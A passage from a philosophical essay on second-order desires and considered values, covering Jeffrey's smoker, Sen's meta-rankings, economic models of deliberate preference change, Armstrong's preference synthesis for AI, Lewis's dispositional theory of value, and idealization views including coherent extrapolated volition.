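- Abstaining: (0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 8) ÷ 0.30 = 2.17
- Preferring to abstain: (0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 8) ÷ 0.15 = 4.00
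- Preferring to smoke: (0.60 × 5 + 0.25 × 1) ÷ 0.85 = 3.82

The smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would rather have the opposite preference. Abstaining scores badly because he will probably be miserable if he abstains. Preferring to abstain scores only slightly better than preferring to smoke because he would smoke two times out of three even if he preferred to abstain.

The calculation assumes that the smoker is unsure of his own preferences. He is only 85 per cent confident that he prefers smoking. If he were certain, both possibilities in the right-hand column would have a probability of zero, and the score for preferring to abstain would be zero divided by zero. This is awkward because he could become certain just by doing the first two sums.

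The example also works only if he acts against his preferences fairly often. Suppose the probabilities were 0.84 and 0.01 in the top row and 0.01 and 0.14 in the bottom row, so that he nearly always did what he preferred. Smoking would score 4.96 and abstaining 7.53, so he would no longer prefer smoking. If he always did what he preferred, the two rankings would have to agree, because learning that he smokes would be the same as learning that he prefers to smoke.

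This matters for economists who define preference as choice. Strohmaier and Messerli describe this definition as common in economics, though they treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, it is hard to say what it would mean for the man to smoke while preferring to abstain, and the conflict can't arise in the way the table describes.

Jeffrey's scores measure how welcome a piece of news would be, not what would happen if the smoker changed his preference. A pill that made him prefer abstaining might also make him abstain nine times out of ten, for an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. He may therefore have a much stronger reason to take the pill than the gap between 4.00 and 3.82 suggests.

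### Ranking whole orderings

Someone who wants to change one preference may have to change others too. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Lane, who prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees. If she comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she has to change another preference as well, or her preferences will be circular.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed that people can rank preference orderings as well as the alternatives themselves. He introduced the idea in *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974) and developed it in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he called such a ranking a meta-ranking. He objected that economists used a single ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare and her actual choices, which may all differ. In a meta-ranking, she can place the ordering she acts on above a purely selfish one but below one that gives more weight to other people.

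Sen applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate. Suppose two fishermen share a lake. Each most wants to overfish while the other holds back. His second choice is for both to hold back, his third is for both to overfish, and his last is to hold back alone. If both act on this ordering, they both overfish and get their third choice.

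If each acts as if his first choice were for both to hold back, and trusts the other to do the same, they both hold back, which is the outcome they really rank second. Each fisherman can therefore see, from a selfish point of view, that they would both do better with less selfish preferences. But he would do better still if the other man alone had them, so a selfish meta-ranking doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, though a moral one might.

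A meta-ranking can be incomplete, and in practice it has to be, because there are too many preference orderings to compare. Three alternatives have 6 strict orderings, but ten have 3,628,800. A person may know that she would like to be less selfish without having compared most of the ways of being less selfish.

Meta-rankings also leave out process desires such as George's objection to the drug, because an ordering doesn't record how George came to have it. Jeffrey's approach can include them, because "I became generous through a drug" is a proposition, and George can rank it below "I became generous through my work".

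### Judging a choice by what it was chosen over

Preferences over preferences are hard to study in practice because observers see what people choose, not which preferences they would like to have. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, tries to connect the two. Ji treats preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. This is closer to Frankfurt's second-order volition than to the physician's wish for a craving.

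*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) opens with a husband whose wife is upset about the undone dishes. He asks why she didn't tell him to do them, and she answers that he should want to. She cares about the dishes and about what his choice reveals.

In the 2025 model, the object of evaluation is a choice together with its menu, meaning the options that were available. The value of choosing x from menu A is

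V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where v measures how good each option is according to the preference the person thinks she ought to have, and r(A) is an option on the menu that serves as a standard of comparison. If there is only one option, the value is zero, because taking it shows nothing about what she prefers.

Suppose she must divide money with a stranger, and v is 8 for a fair division and 3 for a selfish one. If she compares her choice with the worst option, choosing fairly is worth 8 − 3 = 5, and she can feel proud of it. If she compares it with the best option, choosing fairly is worth 8 − 8 = 0 and choosing selfishly is worth 3 − 8 = −5. She can then feel guilt but never pride, and might prefer to have no choice.

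The standard can also depend on the other options on the menu. If a third division gave both people more, she would obviously choose it, and her choice wouldn't show whether she was fair. Ji's model allows her to value her choice more when this best outcome isn't available. Ordinary theories of temptation don't predict that anyone would remove the best outcome from a menu, so it would be evidence for Ji's view if people did this in an experiment.

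Ji also suggests letting people choose who will divide money with them, after seeing how each candidate divided it before. Someone who cares only about money would then have to rank the candidates' preferences. This would test the mathematics, but because it concerns preferences about other people's preferences, it wouldn't show whether anyone wants to change their own.

### Changing what counts

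*Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) proposes a way to tell from a series of choices whether someone could have changed her preferences deliberately.

The model's main example is an employer choosing between job applicants. Each applicant has several attributes, such as years of education, years of experience, and gender. At any time, some attributes are relevant to the employer's choices and she ignores the rest. An attribute such as gender may be relevant without her realising it. In the model, she changes her preferences only by making attributes relevant or irrelevant. How she would rank any given combination of relevant attributes stays the same.

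If someone strictly prefers one of two applicants who differ only in experience, then experience is relevant to her choice. If the applicants differ in both experience and gender, her choice doesn't show which one mattered. The economists then count both as relevant, unless her other choices distinguish between them.

They put two conditions on her choices. The first, Restricted Reversals, requires her to rank one pair of applicants the same way as another if the two pairs match on the relevant attributes. Suppose she considers education and experience, and prefers an applicant with two years' experience to one with none, when neither has any education. If she later considers only experience, she must prefer a graduate with two years' experience to a graduate with none. The comparison is the same because the model treats an ignored attribute as if its value were zero. If she is indifferent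 between the graduates, she violates the condition.

The second condition, Acyclicity, rules out changing her mind about the same attributes without a new reason. Suppose she starts by judging applicants on gender alone, then switches to experience alone. She could instead have kept gender alone, used both attributes or used neither. She can't later move to any of those rejected options unless education, which she wasn't considering before, has become relevant.

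The economists' main theorem proves that the employer's choices meet both conditions if and only if a certain kind of description fits them. The description includes a fixed ordering of attribute combinations, and a meta-preference that ranks the possible sets of relevant attributes. It also specifies, for each step, which attributes the employer is aware of, meaning that she can question them. If m(t) is the set of attributes relevant at time t, then:

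- at time t, she ranks applicants by the fixed ordering, counting only the attributes in m(t)
- m(t + 1) is the set her meta-preference ranks highest among those she can reach, and she can reach a set if it differs from m(t) only in attributes she is aware of

Such a person satisfies Acyclicity because she can always keep her present set, and so changes it only for one she ranks higher. If she later adopts a third set, she must rank that one higher still. She would have chosen it the first time if she could have reached it, so it must differ from her earlier choice in some attribute that she couldn't question then.

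To prove the converse, the economists build a meta-preference from the choices. They assume that at each step she was aware of exactly the attributes she changed, and they rank each set she adopts above those she could have reached earlier. Acyclicity ensures that no two sets are ranked above each other.

The theorem therefore shows that some meta-preference fits her choices. It doesn't show that she has ever thought about that meta-preference or that it reflects her values, since it could equally reflect social pressure or self-interest.

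Boissonnet and colleagues give an example with two voters who start with the same preferences and the same meta-preference. Each wants whichever preferences make her favourite candidate look best. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that strong convictions add 16 points to candidate R's score and 9 to candidate D's. If a voter considers corruption relevant, R's corruption subtracts 10 points from his score and D's honesty adds 4 to his.

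The first voter watches a debate and comes to favour R, with 16 points. She then hears about his corruption. If she treated it as relevant, R would fall to 6 and her favourite would be D, with 13. She would rather have a favourite with 16 points, so she ignores the corruption. The second voter hears about the corruption first and treats it as relevant, because this gives her a favourite with 4 points when she had none before. When she watches the debate, she can only choose whether the candidates' convictions are relevant, so she can't go back to ignoring corruption. She favours D by 13 to 6.

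Both voters count as changing their preferences deliberately. But someone who controlled the order in which they heard things could decide whom each supported. The model has no condition about where a person's awareness comes from, so it doesn't distinguish this kind of influence from an accident of timing.

The unwilling addict also fits the model badly. He is well aware of the drug's pleasure and would like it not to affect his choices, but it does. The economists could define "awareness" to cover only what a person can change, but then the word would no longer have its usual meaning. Their model is more useful for people who can carry out a reform once they have thought of it.

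### What would refute the model

An employer who stopped considering gender, started again and stopped again, with no change in the other attributes, would violate Acyclicity. No fixed meta-preference could produce these changes, so they might be due to nudges, conformity or chance. If she violated Restricted Reversals instead, the observer may have missed an attribute that matters to her, or she may have learned something new about an attribute, such as that experience predicts performance less well than she thought.

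The model also predicts that if gender has become irrelevant to the employer, this should affect every choice in which gender played a part. Boissonnet and colleagues suggest that if someone stops discriminating at work, her political preferences, for example, should also change. If they don't, she may just be obeying a rule at the office.

An observer could protect the model from refutation by inventing attributes after seeing the choices. For example, if gender becomes relevant again, he could say that a new affirmative action policy explains it. That may be true, and the economists allow for such cases, but they say researchers should list the attributes before looking at the choices.

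Indifference is also hard to interpret. In an earlier draft, Boissonnet and colleagues compare two employers who are indifferent between Black and non-Black applicants. One considers race but thinks it makes no difference to productivity, and the other refuses on principle to consider it. They make the same choices until both hear about an affirmative action policy. The first may then start to favour Black applicants, while the second might not.

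### One utility function for the whole person

These models describe preferences at different levels, but anyone acting on a person's behalf also needs to know what to do when the levels conflict. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed combining all of a person's preferences into one utility function that an AI system could use as a goal. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome.

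In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Armstrong explains why he doesn't start from behaviour. He had co-written a proof that nobody can work out a person's preferences from their behaviour without assuming something about how rational they are. For example, a man who keeps losing at chess could be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

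Armstrong looks instead at how people imagine their options. A woman going to a film may picture the evening with and without a friend and prefer to have the friend there. He calls this a partial preference because her mental picture covers only a small part of the world and doesn't determine what she would want in every other situation.

His procedure then combines millions of these partial preferences, including ones the person would have only if someone asked her the right question. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. Armstrong thinks preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, are more fragile, so the procedure combines them without sacrificing too much of any one. The person's meta-preferences can override these defaults. But she can't simply veto the result, because some of her preferences may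 depend on false beliefs, and others may have to change a little to become consistent.

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* shows how meta-preferences can change the weights of other preferences. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. It has many weighted partial preferences, including some about where objects lie on a conveyor belt. It also has a meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter, which reduces the weights of the conveyor-belt preferences to zero. A second meta-preference, that the robot should treat eggs and cubes symmetrically, is too weak to succeed completely, so it only moves the weights closer together.

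The procedure can also account for how reliable a preference is. The robot's answers vary slightly depending on how a question is asked, and it could have a meta-preference for giving less weight to preferences that vary more. This meta-preference is about how to combine preferences rather than which ones to have.

Some of the results depend on fairly arbitrary defaults. At one stage, the robot has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one elsewhere, so the procedure gives the two groups of situations the same average value. This makes some positions on the belt count as better than the floor, although none of the robot's preferences support that ranking. The meta-preference about bins happens to remove the problem, but a robot without it would keep the odd values.

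### Scrolling and reading

How a second-order desire enters the calculation can decide the outcome. Suppose Tess is in bed with her phone and a novel. Her desire to scroll has a strength of 8 and her desire to read has a strength of 5. She also has a second-order desire, with a strength of 2, that her desire to read should win. Here are three simple rules for combining them:

| Rule | Scrolling | Reading | Result |
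|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to reading | 8 | 7 | She scrolls |
| Halve scrolling | 4 | 5 | She reads |
| Give the second-order desire a veto | 8 | 5 | She reads |

Under the first rule, Tess reads only if her second-order desire is stronger than 3. The second rule applies a fixed discount to any desire she rejects, so she reads as long as her desire to scroll is below 10. The veto doesn't depend on how strong the desires are, so she would read even if her second-order desire were a passing whim and she was scrolling for news of a friend in hospital. We can't settle by arithmetic whether higher-order desires deserve this authority, because that is a question about identification.

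Small changes to a rule can also change the choice. A desire for reading to win could count against scrolling as well as for reading. If it adds 2 to the weight for reading and subtracts 2 from the weight for scrolling, Tess reads, by 7 to 6. The robot's wish for symmetry is closer to this rule, since it changes the weights on both sides.

Adding also requires the strengths to be on the same scale. Tess may be able to say that she wants to scroll more than she wants to read, and even roughly how much more. It is much less clear what it would mean for her second-order desire to be a quarter as strong as her desire to scroll. If she had rated scrolling at 80 out of 100 and reading at 50, adding 2 would hardly matter. Halving the 80 would still give the same result, since 40 is less than 50, but someone would have to justify a discount of a half rather than a tenth.

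### Counting one concern twice

Tess's desire to read may already include her wish to be less attached to her phone. Suppose that 2 of its 5 points come from wanting to know what happens in the novel, and the other 3 come from not wanting to be someone who scrolls every night. If her second-order desire expresses the same concern and has a strength of 4, adding it would give reading 9 points and put it ahead of scrolling, but it would count her concern about her phone twice. Counting that concern once, at its full strength of 4, gives reading only 6 points, which leaves it behind scrolling.

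One could ask Tess how much she would want to read if she had no view about her phone habits, but people may not be able to answer that accurately. The error can also get worse at higher levels. If she approves of her second-order desire, a procedure might add a third-order desire and so count her single objection to scrolling yet again.

A meta-preference might strengthen itself. The wish for simple values is itself a simple value, so a rule that gave extra weight to simple values would also favor that wish. Armstrong tries to prevent this by ordering meta-preferences so that each affects only those below it.

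Jeffrey's approach assigns a single value to each combination of act and preference instead of adding the levels together. The 8 in the smoker's table is the value of abstaining and preferring to, all things considered, so it already includes his relief at losing the craving and needs no second-order bonus. The drawback is that a person has to value each combination as a whole. Tess may find that difficult, because she has never spent an evening with the novel without missing her phone.

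### How many levels people have

Jeffrey's notation allows any number of levels, and a procedure could use third-order preferences to settle conflicts between second-order ones. One objection is that most people have few preferences above the second level. Tess wants to read, and she wants to want to read, but she might reasonably be unsure what it would mean to want to want to want to read.

A person's reason for a preference needn't be a higher-order preference. If Tess wants to be a reader because her grandfather was one, her reason is about her grandfather. So asking why they have a preference won't always lead people to a higher-order one, though some say they can keep reaching higher orders this way. When people discover that two of their values conflict, they may also decide by how they feel or what their friends think, without any principle about which value should take priority.

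Asking may also create the preference it is meant to discover. Tess might say yes to the third-order question because yes sounds sensible, and then feel bound by her answer. A designer who built that answer into a program would treat a response to an odd question as a settled part of her outlook.

If the higher levels are mostly empty, Armstrong's defaults will decide many conflicts. He accepts that any method has to make such choices, and he tries to state them openly so that others can object. He also thinks that if a small change to the procedure would lead to disaster, something is wrong with the whole approach. That test is sensible, but it doesn't help with Tess's evening, because neither reading nor scrolling would be a disaster. If she has no view about how to combine her desires, the designer's choice of rule decides whether the program helps her read or scroll.

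## Which desires count as considered values

If we add up the strengths of Tess's desires, her wish to want to read counts as just one more desire. Some philosophers give such wishes a special role by definition. They hold that valuing something is wanting to want it, so Tess values reading and merely feels like scrolling. A person's considered values are the desires or commitments that represent what she cares about after reflection. On these philosophers' view, they would be the second-order desires that survive reflection.

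According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Frankfurt argued that the concept of a desire of one's own can't explain what it is to value something.

### Valuing as wanting to want

The American philosopher David Lewis did go this far, in his contribution to a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of that contribution, describes the theory as naturalistic, because it turns facts about value into facts about human psychology and adds nothing else to the world. It has three steps:

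1. To value something is to desire to desire it.
2. Something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.
3. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means picturing it as vividly and completely as we can.

Lewis first separates valuing from desiring. A thoughtful addict may desire his drugged daze without valuing it, and may hate himself for desiring it. Lewis also avoids saying that to value a thing is to believe it valuable, because that would make his definition of value circular and he would have to explain why such a belief moves people to act.

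The other two steps allow for mistakes. Suppose Tess wants to love long Russian novels but has never opened one. By the first step, she already values them. If she then properly imagined reading one, keeping track of dozens of characters with several names each, she might no longer want to love them. In that case, the novels were never a value, at least for people like her. That qualification is needed because "we" means the speaker and others with similar dispositions. If people differ deeply enough in what they would want to want, values differ between them too.

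This dependence on human psychology is also the theory's main drawback. If people had been disposed to want to want revenge, it seems revenge would have been a value. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply this, but "comes too close for comfort".

### A reward for desiring mud

In 1993 the philosopher Gilbert Harman objected that people can want a desire because it would be useful to have. For example, Frankfurt's physician wants to desire the drug so that he can understand his patients. Lewis's first step implies that he values taking the drug, even though he sees nothing good in taking it.

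Lewis's theory could avoid this by counting only second-order desires that a person has for their own sake. That excludes the physician's desire, but it may exclude too much. The woman in Watson's hospital example clearly values visiting her uncle, but she wants her desire to visit him to win out only because she already thinks the visit is worth making.

Harman's other objection draws on his theory of intention. He held that someone who intends to buy chips also intends that this very intention will get her to the shop. If so, people have attitudes about their own attitudes whenever they act deliberately, so such attitudes can't distinguish valuing a novel from wanting chips. Lewis could answer that intending an intention to work isn't the same as desiring a desire. But Harman's point makes it less plausible that having a higher-order desire is enough for valuing something.

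A stranger example makes the problem of useful desires harder to avoid. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a demon who will cause him severe pain unless he prefers a saucer of mud. In PhilPapers' *buck passing accounts of moral value*, humankind will go extinct unless someone admires the mud for its own sake. In Nye's *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, the demon will hurt a person's loved ones unless she desires an odd number of hairs on her head.

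Suppose a demon pays a million pounds to anyone who desires a saucer of mud. Most people would then want to desire mud, and they would probably still want to after imagining the mud in great detail. But this wouldn't make the mud valuable, because the money gives people a reason to have the desire without giving them any reason to think mud is worth having.

If only second-order desires held for their own sake count, this demon is not a counterexample, because people want to desire mud only for the money. But he could instead pay people to want the desire for mud for its own sake. Anyone who took a pill to acquire that second-order desire would meet even the stricter definition. Lewis can reply that a value depends on what people are generally disposed to want to want, not on what a few of them want after taking a pill. But if everyone took it, he would have to appeal to the dispositions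 people had before taking it, and explain why those still have authority.

The demon is also a problem for theories on which a thing is valuable if it is fitting to desire it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives a less fanciful example. If wanting happiness makes people less likely to get it, they have a good reason not to want it, but happiness is no less desirable. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) discusses a similar case about envy. A rich, touchy man will stop giving presents to any friend he suspects of envying him. His friends have a strong reason not to envy his possessions, but this doesn't affect whether the possessions are enviable.

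One natural response is to separate reasons that come from the object of a desire from reasons that come from the state of having it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this does little to solve the problem. They prefer a proposal on which a reason is of the right kind only if it both justifies the attitude and is what the person favours the thing for. Someone who admires a nurse for her courage has such a reason, since her courage justifies the admiration and is also what he admires in her. The million pounds justifies getting oneself to desire mud, but nobody who then desires the mud for its own sake desires it for the money. Even this proposal fails in some special cases, and they conclude that it isn't clear whether the problem has a solution.

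The demon case has milder versions in ordinary life. A politician may want to love football because voters like a football fan, and a junior lawyer may want to enjoy golf because the partners play. These second-order desires are real, but anyone using them to learn what the two people value should also ask whether they see anything good in the game itself or only in being a person who likes it.

### What an improved version of a person would want

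Full imaginative acquaintance is one form of idealization, the method of asking what a person would want under improved conditions. Murphy (1999) compares several forms. The philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if it could not survive clear and repeated thought about established facts. Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without mistakes. Of the theories Murphy compares, only Railton's uses second-order desires.

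Railton's wording helps with a problem in defining a person's good as whatever she would want with full information. A fully informed Tess would not want to read a detective novel, because she would already know who did it, so by that definition the novel would be no use to her. Under Railton's wording, the novel can still be good for her, because the informed Tess can want her actual, ignorant self to want to read it.

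Carlsmith describes the general view behind such proposals as the claim that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would have a favourable attitude to it after idealization. Without "and because", even someone who thinks values exist independently of us could agree, since well-informed people might simply be good at noticing them. The view is appealing because people seem to make mistakes about what they value. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot, and Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would lose interest if she knew that she supported it only to impress a friend.

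Alfred only needs a fact about his puppy, but more information won't settle every conflict between a person's desires. The psychologist Keith Stanovich concentrates on the conflicts it won't settle. When a smoker wishes he didn't prefer smoking, the conflict pressures him to bring his preference and his wish into line, a process Stanovich calls rational integration. The smoker can lose the taste for cigarettes or stop objecting to it. Stanovich does not think people should always follow the higher-order desire, and he uses Huck Finn as a counterexample.

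This account explains why people find such conflicts uncomfortable. But agreement between levels doesn't show that a person has settled on the right values. Huck could restore agreement by turning Jim in and feeling proud of himself. It can also be unclear what a smoker's second-order preference is. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* lists three things people might mean by it. The smoker might take a pill that stopped him smoking, he might talk and feel in ways typical of someone who wants to quit, or he might edit an AI system's code so that it didn't count smoking among his real preferences. One of these can be true of a smoker without the others. For example, he might refuse the pill because he enjoys his evening cigarette, but still not want a powerful program to plan his future around it.

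Steiner's third meaning resembles a question the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised in 2004 about what goal to give an AI system far more capable than its makers. He called his proposal coherent extrapolated volition. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, even though he asked for box A. Yudkowsky proposed extending this reasoning to humanity as a whole, so that the system would act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would do so only where the resulting wishes agree with one another, and it would extrapolate them "as we wish that extrapolated".

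This proposal uses second-order desires in two places. First, it refers to the people we wish we were, who have the desires we want to have, so a man who wishes he weren't spiteful contributes his wishes without the spite. Second, the last phrase brings in process desires, because it refers to how people want their wishes to develop. Someone might accept an extrapolation in which she hears good arguments, lives among other people and has time to think, but not one in which a program rewires her brain. George, whose colleague secretly drugged him into generosity, would presumably reject one that worked by secret drugging, even if it made him even kinder.

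Here, then, a process desire helps to choose the procedure for deciding between desires, rather than adding weight to one of them. Tess's wish for reading to win supports reading, while a wish about how her values should develop helps to determine how to decide between reading and scrolling, along with everything else.

### Choosing the improvement

Carlsmith was attracted to idealization but came to think it can't provide the single authoritative standard its supporters hope for. He compares people with a robot whose designers have written "maximise paperclips" into the part of its program that stores its goal. Someone could make this robot wiser by adding knowledge and checking that the stored goal stays the same. People have no separate store of goals to check, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires. If a person's values are by definition whatever the idealization produces, it makes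 no sense to require that the idealization leave her values unchanged.

Brainwashing can also turn a tangled set of desires into a tidy one, as it did to Beth, so something else has to exclude bad procedures. Requiring full information isn't neutral, because nobody with an ordinary brain could have it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can't explain what the patterns are for, because the present Carlsmith lacks the concepts, but it insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have discovered something precious, or it may have become alien to Carlsmith despite sharing his childhood.

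The same doubt arises over much smaller changes. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A generous woman learns that it would have this effect on her. If her considered values are those of an idealized self who has read everything, they are selfish. She now thinks the novel would corrupt her, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Full information doesn't settle which description is right.

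Other requirements depend more openly on values. Some idealizations make the person calmer, and others make her more empathetic. A judge who wants to sentence fairly may trust what he thinks when he is calm, while a man deciding whether to forgive his brother may trust what he feels when he misses his brother most. Anyone deciding which mood shows what a person really cares about already needs a view about what is worth caring about.

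Carlsmith finds three difficulties with letting each person choose her own procedure for reflection, as Yudkowsky's last phrase does. First, people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. Second, it isn't clear why a person's views about procedures should override all her other desires, since those views are attitudes of hers too. Watson's complaint about higher-order desires is the same. Third, if her present choice of procedure is final, she can't be wrong about it, yet some people would happily choose a procedure that protected a false belief forever.

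If she should instead use whatever procedure her idealized self would choose, we need to know which idealized self to ask. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. It isn't enough that the person who comes out of a procedure approves of it. Beth came out of her brainwashing delighted with the result, and the dean's team could have made her delighted with the method as well. Adding more checks doesn't help much. If ten copies of a person spend a thousand years reviewing every step, someone can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who reviewed the reviewers.

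### The order of two arguments

A procedure can also give different results for the same person. Suppose Hannah has inherited £200,000 and hasn't decided whether to spend it on her relatives or on strangers who need it more. She will hear two arguments. The first is that suffering is equally bad whoever it happens to, so she has no good reason to favour her relatives. The second is that someone who has to weigh her sister's needs against a stranger's has misunderstood what it is to have a sister.

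If Hannah hears the first argument before the second, she comes to think that favouring one's family needs a justification. The second argument then sounds to her like a description of the bias she is trying to overcome. If she hears them in the other order, she comes to think that loyalty needs no justification, and an argument for ignoring it then seems mistaken to her.

A made-up example shows how the difference can last. Her view starts at 0 on a scale where positive numbers favour strangers and negative numbers favour family. An argument moves her 4 points towards its conclusion if she doesn't yet lean against it, but only 1 point if she does.

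| Order | After the first argument | After both | After hearing both again in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, then family | +4 | +3 | +6 |
| Family, then strangers | −4 | −3 | −6 |

Both Hannahs have heard the same arguments and know the same facts. Neither has made an obvious mistake, and going over the arguments again moves their views further apart. Averaging the two results gives 0, which is where Hannah started. She could let the two Hannahs debate, but someone would have to decide who speaks first, and that choice could affect the result.

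Each change in a person's preferences can alter her meta-preferences, which can then affect the next change she makes. Steiner compares this process to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which represents a person who is recognisably herself but a little more consistent. Or it may run to the ocean, where many different people would end up alike and little of the original person is left. If Hannah starts on a ridge, a small push decides which way she goes. Steiner would like to say that the nearby lake is the better result, but he admits that real people sometimes change in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to say what counts as nearby.

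### If the answers don't agree

Hannah's numbers depend on the assumption that her first conclusion makes her resist the second argument. If each argument always moved her by 4 points, she would return to 0 in either order. Real people hear hundreds of arguments and have many experiences that correct them, so most reasonable procedures might lead a given person to much the same values. Nobody knows whether this is true. It may hold for some questions, such as whether Alfred should take his robot for walks, and not for others.

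Defenders of idealization can also accept that its results sometimes disagree. Some choices can be clear mistakes even if others are hard to judge, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald person may have. Both Hannahs would be horrified if she spent the inheritance on scratch cards, so that would be a mistake on either result. Yudkowsky's proposal already limits the system to acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The system would have grounds to warn Hannah about the scratch cards, but not to divide the money for her. However, this limit leaves her without guidance on the question she was asking.

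Some people think it is always rational to bet that all good procedures for working out one's values lead to the same answer. If they do, a person who ignores them misses something important, and if they don't, she loses nothing by following one. Lukas Gloor thinks this argument works only for someone whose values are still vague. A woman who has spent her life defending animals and is sure of her reasons could lose something she cares about by deferring to a procedure she barely understands. He suggests that people can use cautious procedures to fill in the gaps in their values and protect the convictions they don't want to risk.

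This seems sensible for the animal advocate, but a sect recruit would protect his convictions too. The right level of caution in a procedure depends partly on how good the convictions are, which the procedure was supposed to determine.

Carlsmith responds by treating idealized selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend can reject that self and the parts of him that led to it. On this view, the friend can treat what he would become under certain conditions as one more fact to respond to, and in responding he partly creates his values instead of discovering them. Carlsmith concedes that he can't fully explain how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

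I find this convincing as advice to someone deciding how to live. It is less useful to people who have to act for somebody else, such as Beth's friend, who doubts whether Beth's choice should count.

### What a person is attracted to

One could avoid these difficulties by not idealizing at all. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) defends the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she actually wants. He counts first-order and second-order desires alike and doesn't require them to be autonomous. His one restriction is that a desire must involve genuine attraction. If a person is disposed to pursue something but doesn't find it appealing, look forward to it or feel any enthusiasm for it, her desire for it doesn't affect her welfare.

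The difference shows when two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza. One says he is full and lets the other have it, because he thinks that is the decent thing. He did what he most wanted in the first sense, so a simpler desire theory would imply that he acted in his own interest. But eating the slice appealed to him and giving it away didn't, so on Heathwood's view he made a small sacrifice. If he had looked forward to seeing his friend enjoy it, giving it away might have been better for him.

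Heathwood also describes a smoker who spends a month resisting intense cravings because he knows cigarettes cause cancer. At every moment he does what he most wants, in the sense that he chooses it. He still has a miserable month, and if he then dies of an unrelated aneurysm, the effort has done him no good. Frankfurt would say he had the will he wanted. Both descriptions can be true, because someone can have the will he wants without having a pleasant or rewarding time.

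Some people will object that Heathwood excludes too much. A being might pursue goals without finding anything appealing, and winning a game of chess would still seem good for it. Heathwood thinks this seems right only because readers imagine Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. A being that really didn't mind losing would gain nothing by winning.

A friend or program trying to help Tess could use Heathwood's view to judge what would be good for her, and Lewis's to judge what she values. If scrolling delights her and reading feels like a duty, scrolling may be better for her tonight, even if she values reading. A theory of considered values can accept this, because people often give up some of their own welfare for things they value.

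### Values that reflection finds

Realists about value deny that reflection makes things valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the strongest version of realism using the example of a tennis ball. The ball looks round because it is round, and we can define roundness without mentioning eyesight. In the same way, a realist can say that friendship seems good to thoughtful people because it is good. Lewis's theory is closer to the view that a joke is funny because it amuses normal people under normal conditions.

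*Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* discusses a related view, that someone's reason for going to the shop for ice cream lies in the value of eating it, such as the pleasure it would give her, and not in her wanting it. She might enjoy exercise just as much even if she didn't want to go to the gym and someone had to drag her there. *The Primacy of the Passions* takes the opposite view, that value comes from the order reflection imposes on our desires.

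Realists have an answer to the demon case, because they hold that mud is worthless whatever people want to want. They can also say that one of the two Hannahs may be mistaken, though each will think the other is. If egoism is false, they can explain what is wrong with the novel that turns people into egoists. But Hannah could know that there is a right answer and still not know which order to hear the arguments in.

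If values exist independently of people, it is hard to explain why anyone should care about them. Carlsmith imagines philosophers discovering a proof that the most important thing in the world is to produce as much helium as possible. People understand the proof perfectly but still see no appeal in helium. Some realists accept that this could happen. Others think that fully understanding the good would always move a person, but it is hard to explain how a fact could do this regardless of what she cared about before.

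Smith (1989) tries to keep both an independent standard and a connection with desire, though his subject is moral rightness rather than value in general. An act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if you can relieve someone's pain, relieving it is to that extent desirable. If this principle is valid, a man who knows he can relieve someone's pain and doesn't want to has reasoned badly, like someone who wants an end but not the means to it. All rational creatures would share the resulting desires, so Hannah's starting point and the order of her arguments wouldn't matter. Smith admits that there may be no such principles. In that case, every judgement that an act is right would strictly be false, and we might have to revise our idea of rightness.

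### Three people, five verdicts

The unwilling addict wants to be rid of his craving, so on Lewis's theory he does not value taking the drug. Whether taking it is a value for people like him depends on what they would want to want after imagining it vividly. Vivid imagining may well strengthen the craving, but the test concerns the second-order desire to be rid of it, which could survive. Stanovich would say that the addict's desires conflict and that he has good reason to resolve the conflict by weakening the craving, if he can. Coherent extrapolated volition would probably leave the craving out, because the addict wishes he were someone without it.

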